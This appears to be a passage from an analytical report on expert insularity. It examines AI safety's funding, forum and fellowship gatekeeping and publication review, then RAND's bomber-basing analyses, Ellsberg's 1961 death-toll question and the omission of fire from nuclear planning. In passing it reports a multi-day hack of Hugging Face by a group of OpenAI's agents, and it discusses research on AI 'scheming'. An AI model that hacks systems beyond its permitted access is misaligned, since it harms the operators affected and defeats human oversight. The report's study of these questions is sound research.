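The field that Ahmed and colleagues described has changed considerably. The best overview is *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 dated events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation or the award of a grant. Philosophy and broad strategy fell from 67 per cent of events up to 2013 to 6 per cent since 2024, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. Government bodies, absent at first, now account for 24 per cent of recorded activity and industry for 26 per cent. Oxford's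 Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom developed many of the founding arguments, closed in April 2024, and 24 new organisations opened that year.

One person assembled the dataset and warns that the counts reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. The early figure rests on nine events. One headline finding, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, is doubtful because the dataset must be missing much of the philanthropic money. It contains about $335 million in itemised grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field.

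The field's subject matter has also changed. In 2024 Ahmed advised policymakers to resist the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety and to favor problems with testable solutions over speculative ones. In 2026 Coefficient Giving mentioned in passing that a researcher it funds had helped investigate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a group of OpenAI's agents. Work on loss of control now includes investigating incidents, so it is no longer accurate to call the whole agenda speculative.

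### Who gets in

The most detailed journalism on how closed the community is comes from Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in late 2025. The article criticises the influence of Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. Transformer discloses the funding in the article, which is a small counterexample to Ahmed's complaint that the community has no culture of disclosure. The funding might have led Transformer to soften its criticism, but it gives Transformer no obvious reason to exaggerate.

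Transformer's clearest example of gatekeeping is the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment. Applicants for membership must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. According to an older Alignment Forum page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 members from a short list of organisations and their collaborators could post without review and promote other people's posts to the site. In a discussion headed *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a moderator replied that the team "basically never" invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that it thought good. Another moderator, replying to *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, listed informal routes, including writing comments that members promoted, attending the right event,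 or being "someone whose name I recognize".

These conditions concern contact and reputation, so they fit the definition of expert enclosure, but they don't let members keep an argument from being published. When a non-member submits a post, the Alignment Forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. The post appears on LessWrong, a larger public forum run by the same team, while it awaits a decision and stays there even if it is rejected, so anyone can read and discuss it. Members do control who gets the attention of other specialists, and being published may make little difference to an outsider whom no specialist reads.

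Training programmes are more selective. The best known is MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with established researchers. Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold over three years and that the admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. MATS's more recent *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026 and about 120 offers, or one for every eighteen applicants. Four cohorts earlier, MATS received 1,184 applications, so if the twentyfold figure is right, most of the rise must have come before then.

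MATS has also published its scoring formula, which shows in unusual detail how a selection process can favour existing questions. On the empirical track, research skills count for 50 per cent of an applicant's score, technical execution (machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics) for 35 and soft skills for 15. MATS then multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the mentors' projects, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant.

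Suppose two applicants each score 80 out of 100 on everything, but one has directly relevant experience and the other has only distantly related experience. The first keeps a total of 80. The second's research score contributes 24 points instead of 40, so their total falls to 64. Even a perfect research score would raise it only to 70. About 600 people with the highest totals advanced to the next stage.

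The discount makes sense because a mentor with one summer needs someone who can start quickly, and MATS has separate tracks for policy and theory. Still, the mentors' current projects determine what counts as relevant, so applicants whose backgrounds might suggest a different project start at a disadvantage. This is stronger evidence of steering than anything in the four routes that Ahmed and colleagues describe, although it concerns who is admitted, not what fellows later work on.

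MATS's use of mentor ratings could reinforce the first feature. According to its *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as on skill, execution and knowledge of AI safety, and the programme treats these ratings as the right benchmark for improving its selection. The "mission alignment" criterion is unremarkable if it means caring about the risks, but if it means sharing the mentors' view of which risks matter, the programme would gradually come to select people who agree with it.

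### Money and personal ties

Transformer put Coefficient Giving's spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. That figure is out of date, as Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and related work in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

Coefficient Giving's share of the total may nevertheless be falling. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's grant-makers, lists it as giving about $400 million in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the amount listed for all funders. For 2026 the digest projects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share would then drop to a little over half. Many of the figures are guesses, some money is counted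 twice, and the list leaves out governments and what AI companies spend on their own research. The funders are also not all independent of one another, since Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is helping to start a newer fund on the list. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products safety researchers are supposed to examine.

Few people make these decisions. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it, and according to the digest, the organisation usually finds grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, so concentrated funding can bring outsiders in as well as keep them out. But Jacob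 Tsimerman, who will found the institute, holds a Fields Medal, and an unknown applicant with an unfamiliar question probably shouldn't expect such quick approval.

The personal ties are just as close. Transformer's main example is METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies that build these models, and it has hired from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. METR began as a project of another research group. That group's founder had worked at OpenAI, later took a senior safety post in the American government, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer adds that safety researchers in the San Francisco area commonly have friends and partners at the companies they study. Its sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts of interest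 in good faith.

The ties' effect on the research agenda is harder to establish. Transformer's strongest example of a possible effect is the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a model compute. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to grant-makers associated with them. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to the area reinvented published methods. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* offers some evidence against the claim about grant-makers. It records only about $1 million in interpretability grants and far more papers than that sum would predict, but it misses much of the grant money and does not cover company budgets. Google DeepMind had also just announced cuts to some of its own interpretability work, so even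 if the surge was a fashion, a large laboratory was able to pull back from it.

### What companies let their staff publish

Until about 2022, companies such as OpenAI gave their researchers a fairly large amount of freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure. As the companies began to sell products, they restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, not how good it was.

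He added that the review "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company will not release. When the review deters people from starting a project, it leaves no record. A former researcher at the company, possibly the same man, said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

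This testimony is the most direct evidence in Transformer's article that gatekeeping changes what people study. But it comes from one or two anonymous people at one company, and they don't name a dropped question, so it doesn't pass the test for omitted questions. It also points to a commercial motive, which could lead a company to suppress an embarrassing result however plainly it was written.

### The case for a small, fast community

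Insiders have a reasonable defence of these arrangements, mainly that they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, who had been choosing members for a new research team, said that he has to vet a stranger but can simply message someone he already knows. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and so many reviewers were passing it to ChatGPT that a leading conference published a statement condemning the practice. Forum discussion, by contrast, is often detailed and begins within days.

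At first, most academics regarded the AI safety community's concerns as fringe, so the community could hardly rely on them to review its papers or train its students.

Other reasons for not publishing in the usual venues are less impressive. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed those that safety researchers outside universities gave when he asked them. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy and did not want to.

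The defence is stronger for some kinds of mistake than for others. A knowledgeable friend can find an error in a proof or an experiment faster than a journal can, and probably more reliably. But someone who shares the researcher's assumptions is unlikely to notice a question that both of them have left out. Researchers quoted in Transformer raise this worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals. They say that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of these papers, and that people who already fear such behaviour may read too much into what they see. They compare this with the 1970s, when researchers who hoped to teach apes language over-interpreted the animals' signs. Even a slow outside reviewer would help here. The argument from speed also relies on forecasts from the same community, though rapid progress since 2022 has made those forecasts look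 much better.

### Seventeen insiders

One set of interviews suggests that the AI safety community's habits have not produced uniform opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research group FAR.AI, draws on interviews with seventeen AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean found less agreement than he expected and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer.

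Seven of the seventeen thought that the first AI to match people at nearly all economically valuable mental work would resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. In the standard story of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, a system with the wrong goals takes control. Seven people broadly accepted this story and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. These counts are minimums because McLean did not raise every topic with every person.

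McLean's sample has gaps. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, was available, although several participants criticised it. McLean also looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, which would tend to increase disagreement.

That last condition limits what the interviews can show about narrowing. McLean asked when human-level AI would arrive, whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, what would prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. People can share an agenda and still disagree about all of these, just as Robert McNamara and Brown disagreed about how many weapons stability required. The disagreement is evidence that members don't all think alike, but the critics object mainly to which questions members ask.

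The interviews contain better evidence on that complaint, though it is mixed. Participants often rejected McLean's definition of human-level AI, or told him that another question was more interesting and answered that one instead, which suggests they could think outside a framework. Yet when he asked about mistakes, common answers included that the community was too insular, had too little independent thought, and had historically ignored policy as a way of making AI safer. Policy is a plausible example of an omitted question, but insiders had noticed the omission by 2024, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows governance growing quickly by then.

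According to McLean, outsiders might also misjudge the field because its members leave many of their ideas and opinions unwritten, and share them, if at all, over lunch at work. An observer who worked inside a safety team, as Gusterson lived among the Livermore scientists, could hear them. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed then worked, announced that her group was also studying how alignment researchers work day to day. The newest field study, by Bo and colleagues (2026), relies on interviews and a survey. Its researchers have all done studies with human participants, and three also engage with technical AI safety. They know the field well but have a professional interest in seeing more research of this kind.

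### A code for safety claims

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a written code to correct the field's habits. He argues that most AI research shows that a system can do something, so a good average counts as success. Safety researchers have to show that a system will *not* do something, even under pressure from an adversary, so rare failures matter more than the average. Navaie concludes that safety claims need stricter checking than ordinary AI research and do not currently get it.

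As a first test, he examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and no second person has confirmed his coding. A larger study is under way.

The code's eight principles would require researchers, among other things, to register their plans in advance, report failures, disclose funding and privileged access to models, and have at least one independent team try to overturn any major safety claim. The requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label conjectures, note uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a system must meet all eight principles.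 This answers part of the argument from speed, because most early research could continue much as before.

Navaie would also let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material if a committee with outside members approved. The committee would publish a signed record of the kind of material withheld, with a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. At a company like OpenAI, people could then challenge some decisions that would otherwise be made silently. The process would not help with projects that researchers never start because they expect a refusal.

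The code is better suited to identifying weak answers than unasked questions. The one provision likely to bring in people with different questions is a call for "cross disciplinary audits" under Navaie's eighth principle. His scoring guide lists the eighth principle as "decision relevance" and omits the audits, so a paper could earn full marks without review by anyone from another discipline.

Navaie has so far tried out only the scoring, not the code. He reports that in an audit of eight published alignment papers, the scores agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that people can apply the guide consistently to finished papers. No one has yet tested whether following the code would improve research or slow it down too much. Navaie sets out four stages for validating the code and hopes that journals, funders and laboratories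 will adopt it.

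## RAND's history: how analysts chose what to count

Some of the theory Cohn heard came from the RAND Corporation, where analysts wrote down what they compared and how they scored it. Many of their reports are now public. Unlike a year of remembered conversations, these reports let readers check which costs an analyst counted, and sometimes whether a different choice would have changed his advice.

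RAND, whose name is short for "research and development", began in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. General Henry Arnold, who had commanded the Army Air Forces during the war, wanted scientists to keep planning for the service in peacetime. Hounshell (1997) recounts in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* that Douglas came to fear that housing the Air Force's adviser would make it harder to sell aircraft to the Air Force. In 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit organisation in Santa Monica, California, with help from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's work until 1962.

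People at RAND liked to call it a university without students. Its research was strongly biased towards engineering, with missiles, electronics and aircraft taking 62 per cent of the research budget in early 1949, and social science and economics together taking 17 per cent. But its founders did discuss how much their analysis could leave out. At a meeting in December 1946, the Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks advised them to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons and their physical effects, because every step away from those data added uncertainty. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician on RAND's staff, wanted methods that took account of behaviour and context. According to Hounshell, the group settled on something closer to Helmer's proposal.

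### From objective to ranking

RAND became known for systems analysis, a method of choosing among weapons, or ways of using them, by estimating what each would achieve and cost. The analyst starts with an objective, such as destroying a certain set of factories. He lists the alternatives and builds a model, a set of assumptions and equations that predict how each alternative would perform. He then chooses a criterion, the measure for comparing the alternatives, such as the cost per factory destroyed. Finally, he calculates each alternative's score and ranks them.

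The steps before the calculation can settle the ranking, even though it looks like the calculation's result. An alternative that nobody lists cannot be ranked first, and an analyst who leaves a cost out of the model has in effect set it at zero.

A harm that is the same under every alternative cannot change the ranking either, however large it is. Suppose two bombing plans would destroy the same factories and kill the same number of people living nearby. Counting the deaths would not favour either plan, so an analyst can leave them out and still compare the plans correctly. The deaths do matter to whether the factories should be destroyed at all, but that was decided when the objective was set.

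### The cheapest damage

RAND's first large systems analysis went wrong because of its criterion. The mathematician Edwin Paxson and his team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. They finished the study under great pressure, soon after the United States discovered in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. They assumed a campaign of one strike, and their criterion was the most damage at the lowest cost in dollars. The option that scored best was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War.

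Hounshell calls the study a debacle. Air Force officers, most of whom were pilots, hated it because they had hoped for a bomber that would far outperform existing aircraft. The study's problems went beyond pilots' taste for better planes, because Paxson had also ignored how little fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that an atomic bomb needs) the United States had.

A hypothetical example shows how much such an omission can matter. An air force wants to hit 100 targets and can buy either cheap bombers or advanced ones. Each aircraft carries one bomb, and any that fails to reach its target is lost.

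| | Cheap bomber | Advanced bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one aircraft | $2 million | $5 million |
| Share that reach the target | 40% | 80% |
| Aircraft needed for 100 targets | 250 | 125 |
| Cost of the aircraft | $500 million | $625 million |
| Cost including bombs at $2 million each | $1,000 million | $875 million |

The cheap bomber costs $125 million less if the analyst counts only aircraft, but $125 million more once he includes the bombs. The cost per target is (*a* + *b*)/*p*, where *a* is the price of the aircraft, *b* the price of the bomb and *p* the share of aircraft that get through. With these figures, the two options cost the same when a bomb costs $1 million, and the advanced bomber is cheaper at any higher bomb price. If the country has only 150 bombs and cannot make more in time, price hardly matters, because the cheap bombers could hit only 60 targets while the advanced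 ones could hit all 100 with bombs to spare.

The table still leaves out the crews. With ten men to an aircraft, hitting all 100 targets would mean losing 1,500 men in the cheap bombers or 250 in the advanced ones.

Paxson's omission is poor evidence that jargon narrows thought, because he left out a weapon and the strategists had plenty of words for weapons. Secrecy may have been the cause. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled nuclear research, restricted RAND's access to its data in those years, though Hounshell does not connect this with Paxson's mistake.

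RAND's staff reviewed their methods at length afterwards. They used the term "specification problem" for their difficulty in deciding what they were trying to maximise, what they should maximise, and whether anyone could do it for something as uncertain as a nuclear war. A second large study, on air defence, also disappointed them. They gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems, including where the Air Force should base its bombers.

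### The air-base study

The Air Force's main bomber for the later 1950s was the B-47, which could attack a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from targets in the Soviet Union. The Air Force therefore planned to move most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s to overseas bases once a war began and fly them from there.

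This was sensible in terms of efficiency. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told senators that an aircraft that had to refuel two or three times in the air could fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. Early in RAND's study, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) compared bases by cost per sortie (one mission by one aircraft) in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*. In a very rough calculation, B-47s that flew from American bases and landed overseas to refuel cost about two and a half times as much per sortie as B-47s stationed overseas. When they compared cost per bomber instead, ignoring how often each aircraft could fly, the two systems cost about the same.

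Wohlstetter and Rowen said that neither ratio measured exactly what they wanted. Both left out the aircraft that would be lost over enemy defences, and estimates of the overseas bases' vulnerability remained uncertain. They would not choose between the systems until they had calculated whole campaigns.

Two years later Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, had done so. RAND numbered the report R-266. Their criterion was now the three-year cost of a force that could destroy a set of Soviet industrial targets *while* Soviet aircraft were bombing its bases. They tested several levels of attack, from 30 atomic bombs aimed at the American bomber force to 240. For the B-47 they obtained these costs, in billions of dollars:

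| Soviet attack | Based in the US, refuelling on the ground overseas | Based overseas in wartime | Based in the US, refuelling in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.4 | 32.5 | 40.1 |
| Moderate | 26.4 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| High | 34.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |

Basing the bombers overseas was $7.6 billion cheaper than refuelling them in the air under a low level of attack, but $1.2 billion more expensive under a moderate one, because more bombers would be destroyed on the ground. Under the heaviest attack, the overseas force needed 4,313 B-47s to do its job, including 3,020 to replace those destroyed at their bases. The report's figures imply a cost of about $9.8 million per bomber, so the replacements would have cost nearly $30 billion, almost half of the total cost.

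Ground refuelling ranked first at every level because it was cheaper as well as less vulnerable. Adding a refuelling base raised the cost of a bomber wing by about 15 per cent, while stationing the wing overseas in peacetime raised it by more than 50 per cent. Tankers were far more expensive than either. Bombers that stopped overseas for only two or three hours were also unlikely to be there when an attack came, and this advantage did not depend much on how many bombs the Soviet Union had.

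The study also found that a single mass attack could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if it caught them on their American bases. With adequate warning the loss would be under 20 per cent, but many bases were too close to the edge of the radar network to get that warning. Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted the Air Force to evacuate automatically when unidentified aircraft appeared on radar, and to separate the plan for saving its bombers from the plan for sending them to attack.

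RAND's study of bomber bases is probably the best evidence that outside experts can widen an agenda. Anyone who compares bases by the missions they could support is assuming that the bombers will survive. Once the analysts asked how many would survive, a base's closeness to the enemy became a weakness as well as a strength. They reached this result in the Air Force's own technical language, with more abstraction than before. Hounshell thinks the study may have influenced Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems study up to 1962.

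Perry (1969), in *The Air Force and Operations Research*, explains why the Air Force's own analysts were less likely to take on such questions. A headquarters analyst who raised them would have been pressing his superiors to consider actions they would instinctively reject, and "Prudent men do not take such positions". Headquarters analysts mostly stayed with small, easily quantified problems. Perry gives a British parallel from before the Second World War, when civilians carried out the main studies of radar, bombing accuracy and interception for the Royal Air Force, and in every case the results disappointed senior officers. Perry worked at RAND, so he had some reason to think well of outside advisers.

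The Air Force had already taken some account of the danger, however. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that its existing plan allowed for the vulnerability of the bases at a time when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs. It also had a plan for evacuating its American bases and had begun to adopt refuelling bases for some B-47s. Wohlstetter's team had presented their findings to the Air Force, so they may have prompted some of that change, but the report alone cannot show how much.

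### What the base study left out

Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged fixing some things in advance. In most of their calculations, the only target was Soviet industry. They distributed the Soviet defences among "target cities" according to the number of aiming points in each. The tables comparing the systems list bombers, tankers, strikes and dollars, but not the people in those cities. Counting them would probably not have changed the ranking, because every system had to destroy the same targets.

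Deaths in the countries that hosted the bases, by contrast, would have varied from one system to another. The Air Force had expected to put about two-fifths of its overseas bases in Britain and French Morocco. Bombers stationed there would attract atomic attacks. Refuelling bases would be less attractive targets, but the report suggests using feints and dummy B-47s to make the enemy waste bombs on empty ones. It treats a "very substantial waste of enemy bombs" as an advantage, although those bombs would still have exploded in the host countries.

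The report does discuss the host countries, but as places whose governments might refuse land or permission to station more men. The air-refuelled system did best on this measure because it needed no overseas bases. It cost nearly twice as much as the preferred system, but it might also have done best in a comparison that counted allied deaths. It is hard to say how large the difference would have been, because the Soviet Union might have attacked Britain and other allies whether or not American bombers were there.

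Allied deaths are therefore a plausible example of a question the main comparison left out. They mattered, and analysts who could estimate how long fallout would close an airfield could have roughly estimated its effects on the nearest town. But it is hard to blame their language for the omission. The Air Force was paying for advice about its bombers, and the analysts may have thought allied civilians were a matter for diplomats.

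### RAND's own warnings

Some of the clearest warnings about this kind of analysis came from inside RAND. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, an internal working paper from the same year as the base report, the economists Alchian and Kessel (1954) told their colleagues that systems analyses might "do more harm than good" in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which people used the analyses changed.

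RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) describes formulating the problem as crucial. It advises analysts to go through the process more than once, create alternatives as well as eliminate them, accept that no inquiry can be complete, and remember that the question is important and the model is not. If Paxson's team had followed this advice, they might have reconsidered their criterion when it favored a fleet of old-fashioned bombers.

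In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, Quade (1966) separated the difficulties that come with the problem from those the analyst brings to it. The first group includes choosing a measure of effectiveness, treating uncertainty and handling what he called "nonquantifiables". The second includes bias and giving too little attention to formulating the problem. He still thought systems analysis offered a decision-maker more than older methods did.

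RAND's analysts wrote about the criterion problem for more than a decade, which suggests they could see the limits of their method. Their warnings aren't evidence that anyone acted on them, and were mainly advice on how to do the analysis well. An analyst could follow all of that advice and find an excellent measure of how efficiently a force destroys Soviet cities without ever asking whether it should destroy them.

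### Ellsberg's question

In the spring of 1961, a RAND analyst named Daniel Ellsberg asked the American military how many people its war plans would kill. RAND had lent him to the office of the secretary of defense, and he specialised in how orders to use nuclear weapons would travel from the president to the pilots. Ellsberg (2009) writes in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that colleagues on the Air Force planning staff were convinced nobody had ever calculated the total. He later told Democracy Now! that they had exact figures for the targets and the aircraft but not for the victims.

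His motive was tactical. He had drafted new guidance for the war plans and expected the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to resist it. If they had to admit that they had no estimate, or produced an absurdly low one, the secretary of defense would be in a stronger position. He limited his question to the Soviet Union and China so that the Chiefs could not ask for more time to estimate deaths in Albania. Robert Komer, a White House aide, sent the question to them in President Kennedy's name.

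The Joint Chiefs answered within about a week, without embarrassment. Their graph showed deaths rising in a straight line from 275 million in the first hours to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and fallout. Ellsberg then drafted a second question, about the rest of the world. The reply added roughly 100 million deaths in eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million in western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet Union and China. Fallout from an attack on the submarine pens at Leningrad would wipe out Finland. Ellsberg puts the total at about 600 million.

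The estimate counted only deaths from American weapons, not from Soviet retaliation, and it left out deaths from fire. The plan hardly distinguished between the ways a war might begin. It targeted every large city in the Soviet Union and China, even if China had taken no part in the dispute.

Somebody on the Joint Chiefs' staff either had figures for the total number of deaths or could produce them quickly, so the American military as a whole had not overlooked the question. But officers who worked on the plans had not seen the figures. Cohn later found a similar division of labour among the strategists she studied.

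The episode also complicates Cohn's finding that analysts ignored plain English. The question in Kennedy's name, "how many people will be killed", got a prompt and precise reply. The obvious difference is that a president did not need the right vocabulary to be heard.

Ellsberg's figures and his description of the planners' ignorance are recollections, written almost half a century later, after decades of anti-nuclear campaigning. He does not claim to have been wiser than the others. In 1961 he accepted the logic of deterrence and had been working hard to ensure that American forces could retaliate. He knew many of the planners, drank beer with some of them, and considered them conscientious and patriotic. The number shocked him, though he had asked for it to win a bureaucratic argument.

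### Rapoport, Green and Kahn

Academic critics outside RAND thought that the trouble lay deeper than a missing number. Anatol Rapoport was a game theorist at the University of Michigan, so the strategists could not easily dismiss him as someone who did not understand their mathematics. His argument in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally among risky actions, a person needs a probability and a value for each possible outcome.
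2. Nobody can derive the probability of nuclear war from experience, because there has been no series of such wars to count. Any figure expresses the analyst's own belief.
3. Nor can mathematics supply the values. No calculation shows how many deaths a political aim is worth.
4. When both sides can lose, game theory may offer no single rational answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.
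5. A strategist who nevertheless presents his advice as simply rational has therefore put in his own assumptions about the enemy and about what is worth having.

Rapoport concluded that strategic thinking tends to drive out conscience, because people who think strategically focus on how to defeat an opponent and take the conflict for granted.

The second premise applies less to R-266 than to much other strategic writing. Wohlstetter's team did not need to know how likely a heavy attack was, because ground refuelling ranked first whether the enemy used 30 bombs or 240. An analyst can do without probabilities when one option is best under every assumption, but not when the best option depends on the assumption, as it did for second place in the same study. This reasoning also does not answer the third premise, because the team never varied the value of destroying Soviet industry.

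In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green questioned the authority that the strategists claimed. People defer to scientists because scientists test their theories, he reasoned, but nobody could test a theory of thermonuclear war. Deterrence theories depended on political judgements, which citizens may dispute, about what Soviet leaders wanted and how calmly governments would behave in a crisis. Theorists who started from those assumptions gave little serious attention to alternatives such as disarmament, or to whether it is right to threaten millions of civilians. By presenting their conclusions as expertise, he argued, they discouraged the public from joining a debate it had every right to join. In this report's terms, Green was accusing them of expert enclosure.

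Some defenders of systems analysis accepted much of this. Perry quotes Alain Enthoven, one of its leading advocates: "Value judgments are an integral part of the analysis". Enthoven thought that an analyst should show policymakers where those judgements came in so they could substitute their own. That is a good answer to Green if analysts do it and if people other than policymakers can see the result. R-266 named its target system, but it was written for the Air Force, and the public could not read it at the time.

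Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND who later founded the Hudson Institute, gave the best-known reply to people who found the study of nuclear war indecent. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), he compared nuclear war with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which lasted as long as it did partly because respectable people would not talk about it. Refusing to analyse a war does not prevent it, and may leave a government with no plan except an all-out attack. The plan Ellsberg uncovered, which had a single list of targets for almost any war, is a good example.

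Kahn extended the argument later in the 1960s in *Ways To Go Wrong*, written with his colleague Wiener. Kahn and Wiener criticise people who oppose giving the military constructive advice on the grounds that it lends the powerful a "veneer" of rationality. They think holding back such advice usually "makes or leaves things worse than they need be". The first of their ten ways to go wrong is to use criteria that are too narrow. They describe seeing officials agree that a new issue was important and then neglect it because it was in nobody's "mission". They wanted research organisations to act as a "lobby for the future" and press for whatever the existing criteria left out.

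This only partly answers Rapoport and Green. Both had analysed nuclear strategy at book length, and they objected to the assumptions and the claim of authority, not to thinking about the subject. Kahn and Wiener come closer to them in a passage on morality, which concedes that people judge consequences so badly that flatly prohibiting certain means may produce better results. They found this argument persuasive on many kinds of issue, but thought social conditions were changing too fast to rely on received principles for major policy.

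Kahn studied how to shelter civilians, how an economy and a population might recover after a nuclear war, and how to limit genetic damage from radiation, so the charge that RAND counted only weapons does not fit his work. Hounshell observes that most people found these studies highly unpalatable. Some of the resistance came from inside RAND. When Kahn circulated his paper "Why shelters?" in 1958, one research manager seems to have been unhappy that it was leaving the Air Force's circle, and a colleague considered it "undesirable". Critics still objected when Kahn included people in the calculation, because he used the results to argue that a country could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win it.

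### How far insiders corrected themselves

RAND's staff recognised that Paxson's study had failed, argued about why, and within about four years produced an analysis with a much better criterion. That record counts against Perry's view, which he thought obvious, that "no organization ever succeeds in reforming itself". But the staff had strong reasons to improve. The Air Force had hated the first study, and the mistake in the second case would have lost it thousands of bombers. In both cases the Air Force could see, by its own standards, that something was wrong.

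No such pressure applied to the choice of targets or to deaths among allies and neutrals, because an air force could ignore them without losing any aircraft. RAND's work was narrower probably because of habit and the way the Air Force had framed the problem, as well as the Air Force's money. RAND could apparently defend its independence when it chose to. In 1962, when the Air Force tried to rein it in under pressure from Congress, RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down, and the Air Force gave way.

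Ellsberg did question what the plans were for. His work as an insider, including a tour of command posts across the Pacific, had taught him enough to ask, but he had the authority to get an answer because he asked from the office of the secretary of defense, with the White House behind him. Perry similarly observed that major changes in the Air Force usually began with an investigating body, a consulting organisation or an executive committee.

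Even then, getting an answer was easier than changing the plan. According to Ellsberg, Kennedy did not dismiss the Joint Chiefs or order them to dismantle what they had built, and both he and Lyndon Johnson kept accepting the risks Eisenhower had accepted.

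## A question nuclear planners left out: damage from fire

The death toll that the Joint Chiefs gave Ellsberg in 1961 left out fire, and so did the calculations behind the war plans. For decades, planners decided how many weapons to use on a target by estimating the damage from blast alone, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima and American incendiary raids had burned Tokyo a few months before that. In her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford sociologist Lynn Eden set out to explain the omission.

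Planners who underestimate the damage each weapon does will ask for too many weapons. Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, contends that by counting only blast damage, nuclear planners could demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. Leaving out fire also made any attack look less deadly than it would have been.

### Blast and heat

A nuclear explosion produces a wave of compressed air, which knocks buildings down, and a flash of light and heat, which can set them alight. Engineers measure blast by overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). In *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, the physicist Theodore Postol (1986) considered a one-megaton bomb, equal to a million tons of TNT. If the bomb explodes two kilometres up, the blast wave still has an overpressure of 5 psi, enough to flatten a wooden house,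 6.4 kilometres away. If it explodes slightly higher on a clear day, it might start fires out to 12 kilometres. The area within range of fire would then be about 450 square kilometres, three and a half times the area exposed to at least 5 psi, which is about 130.

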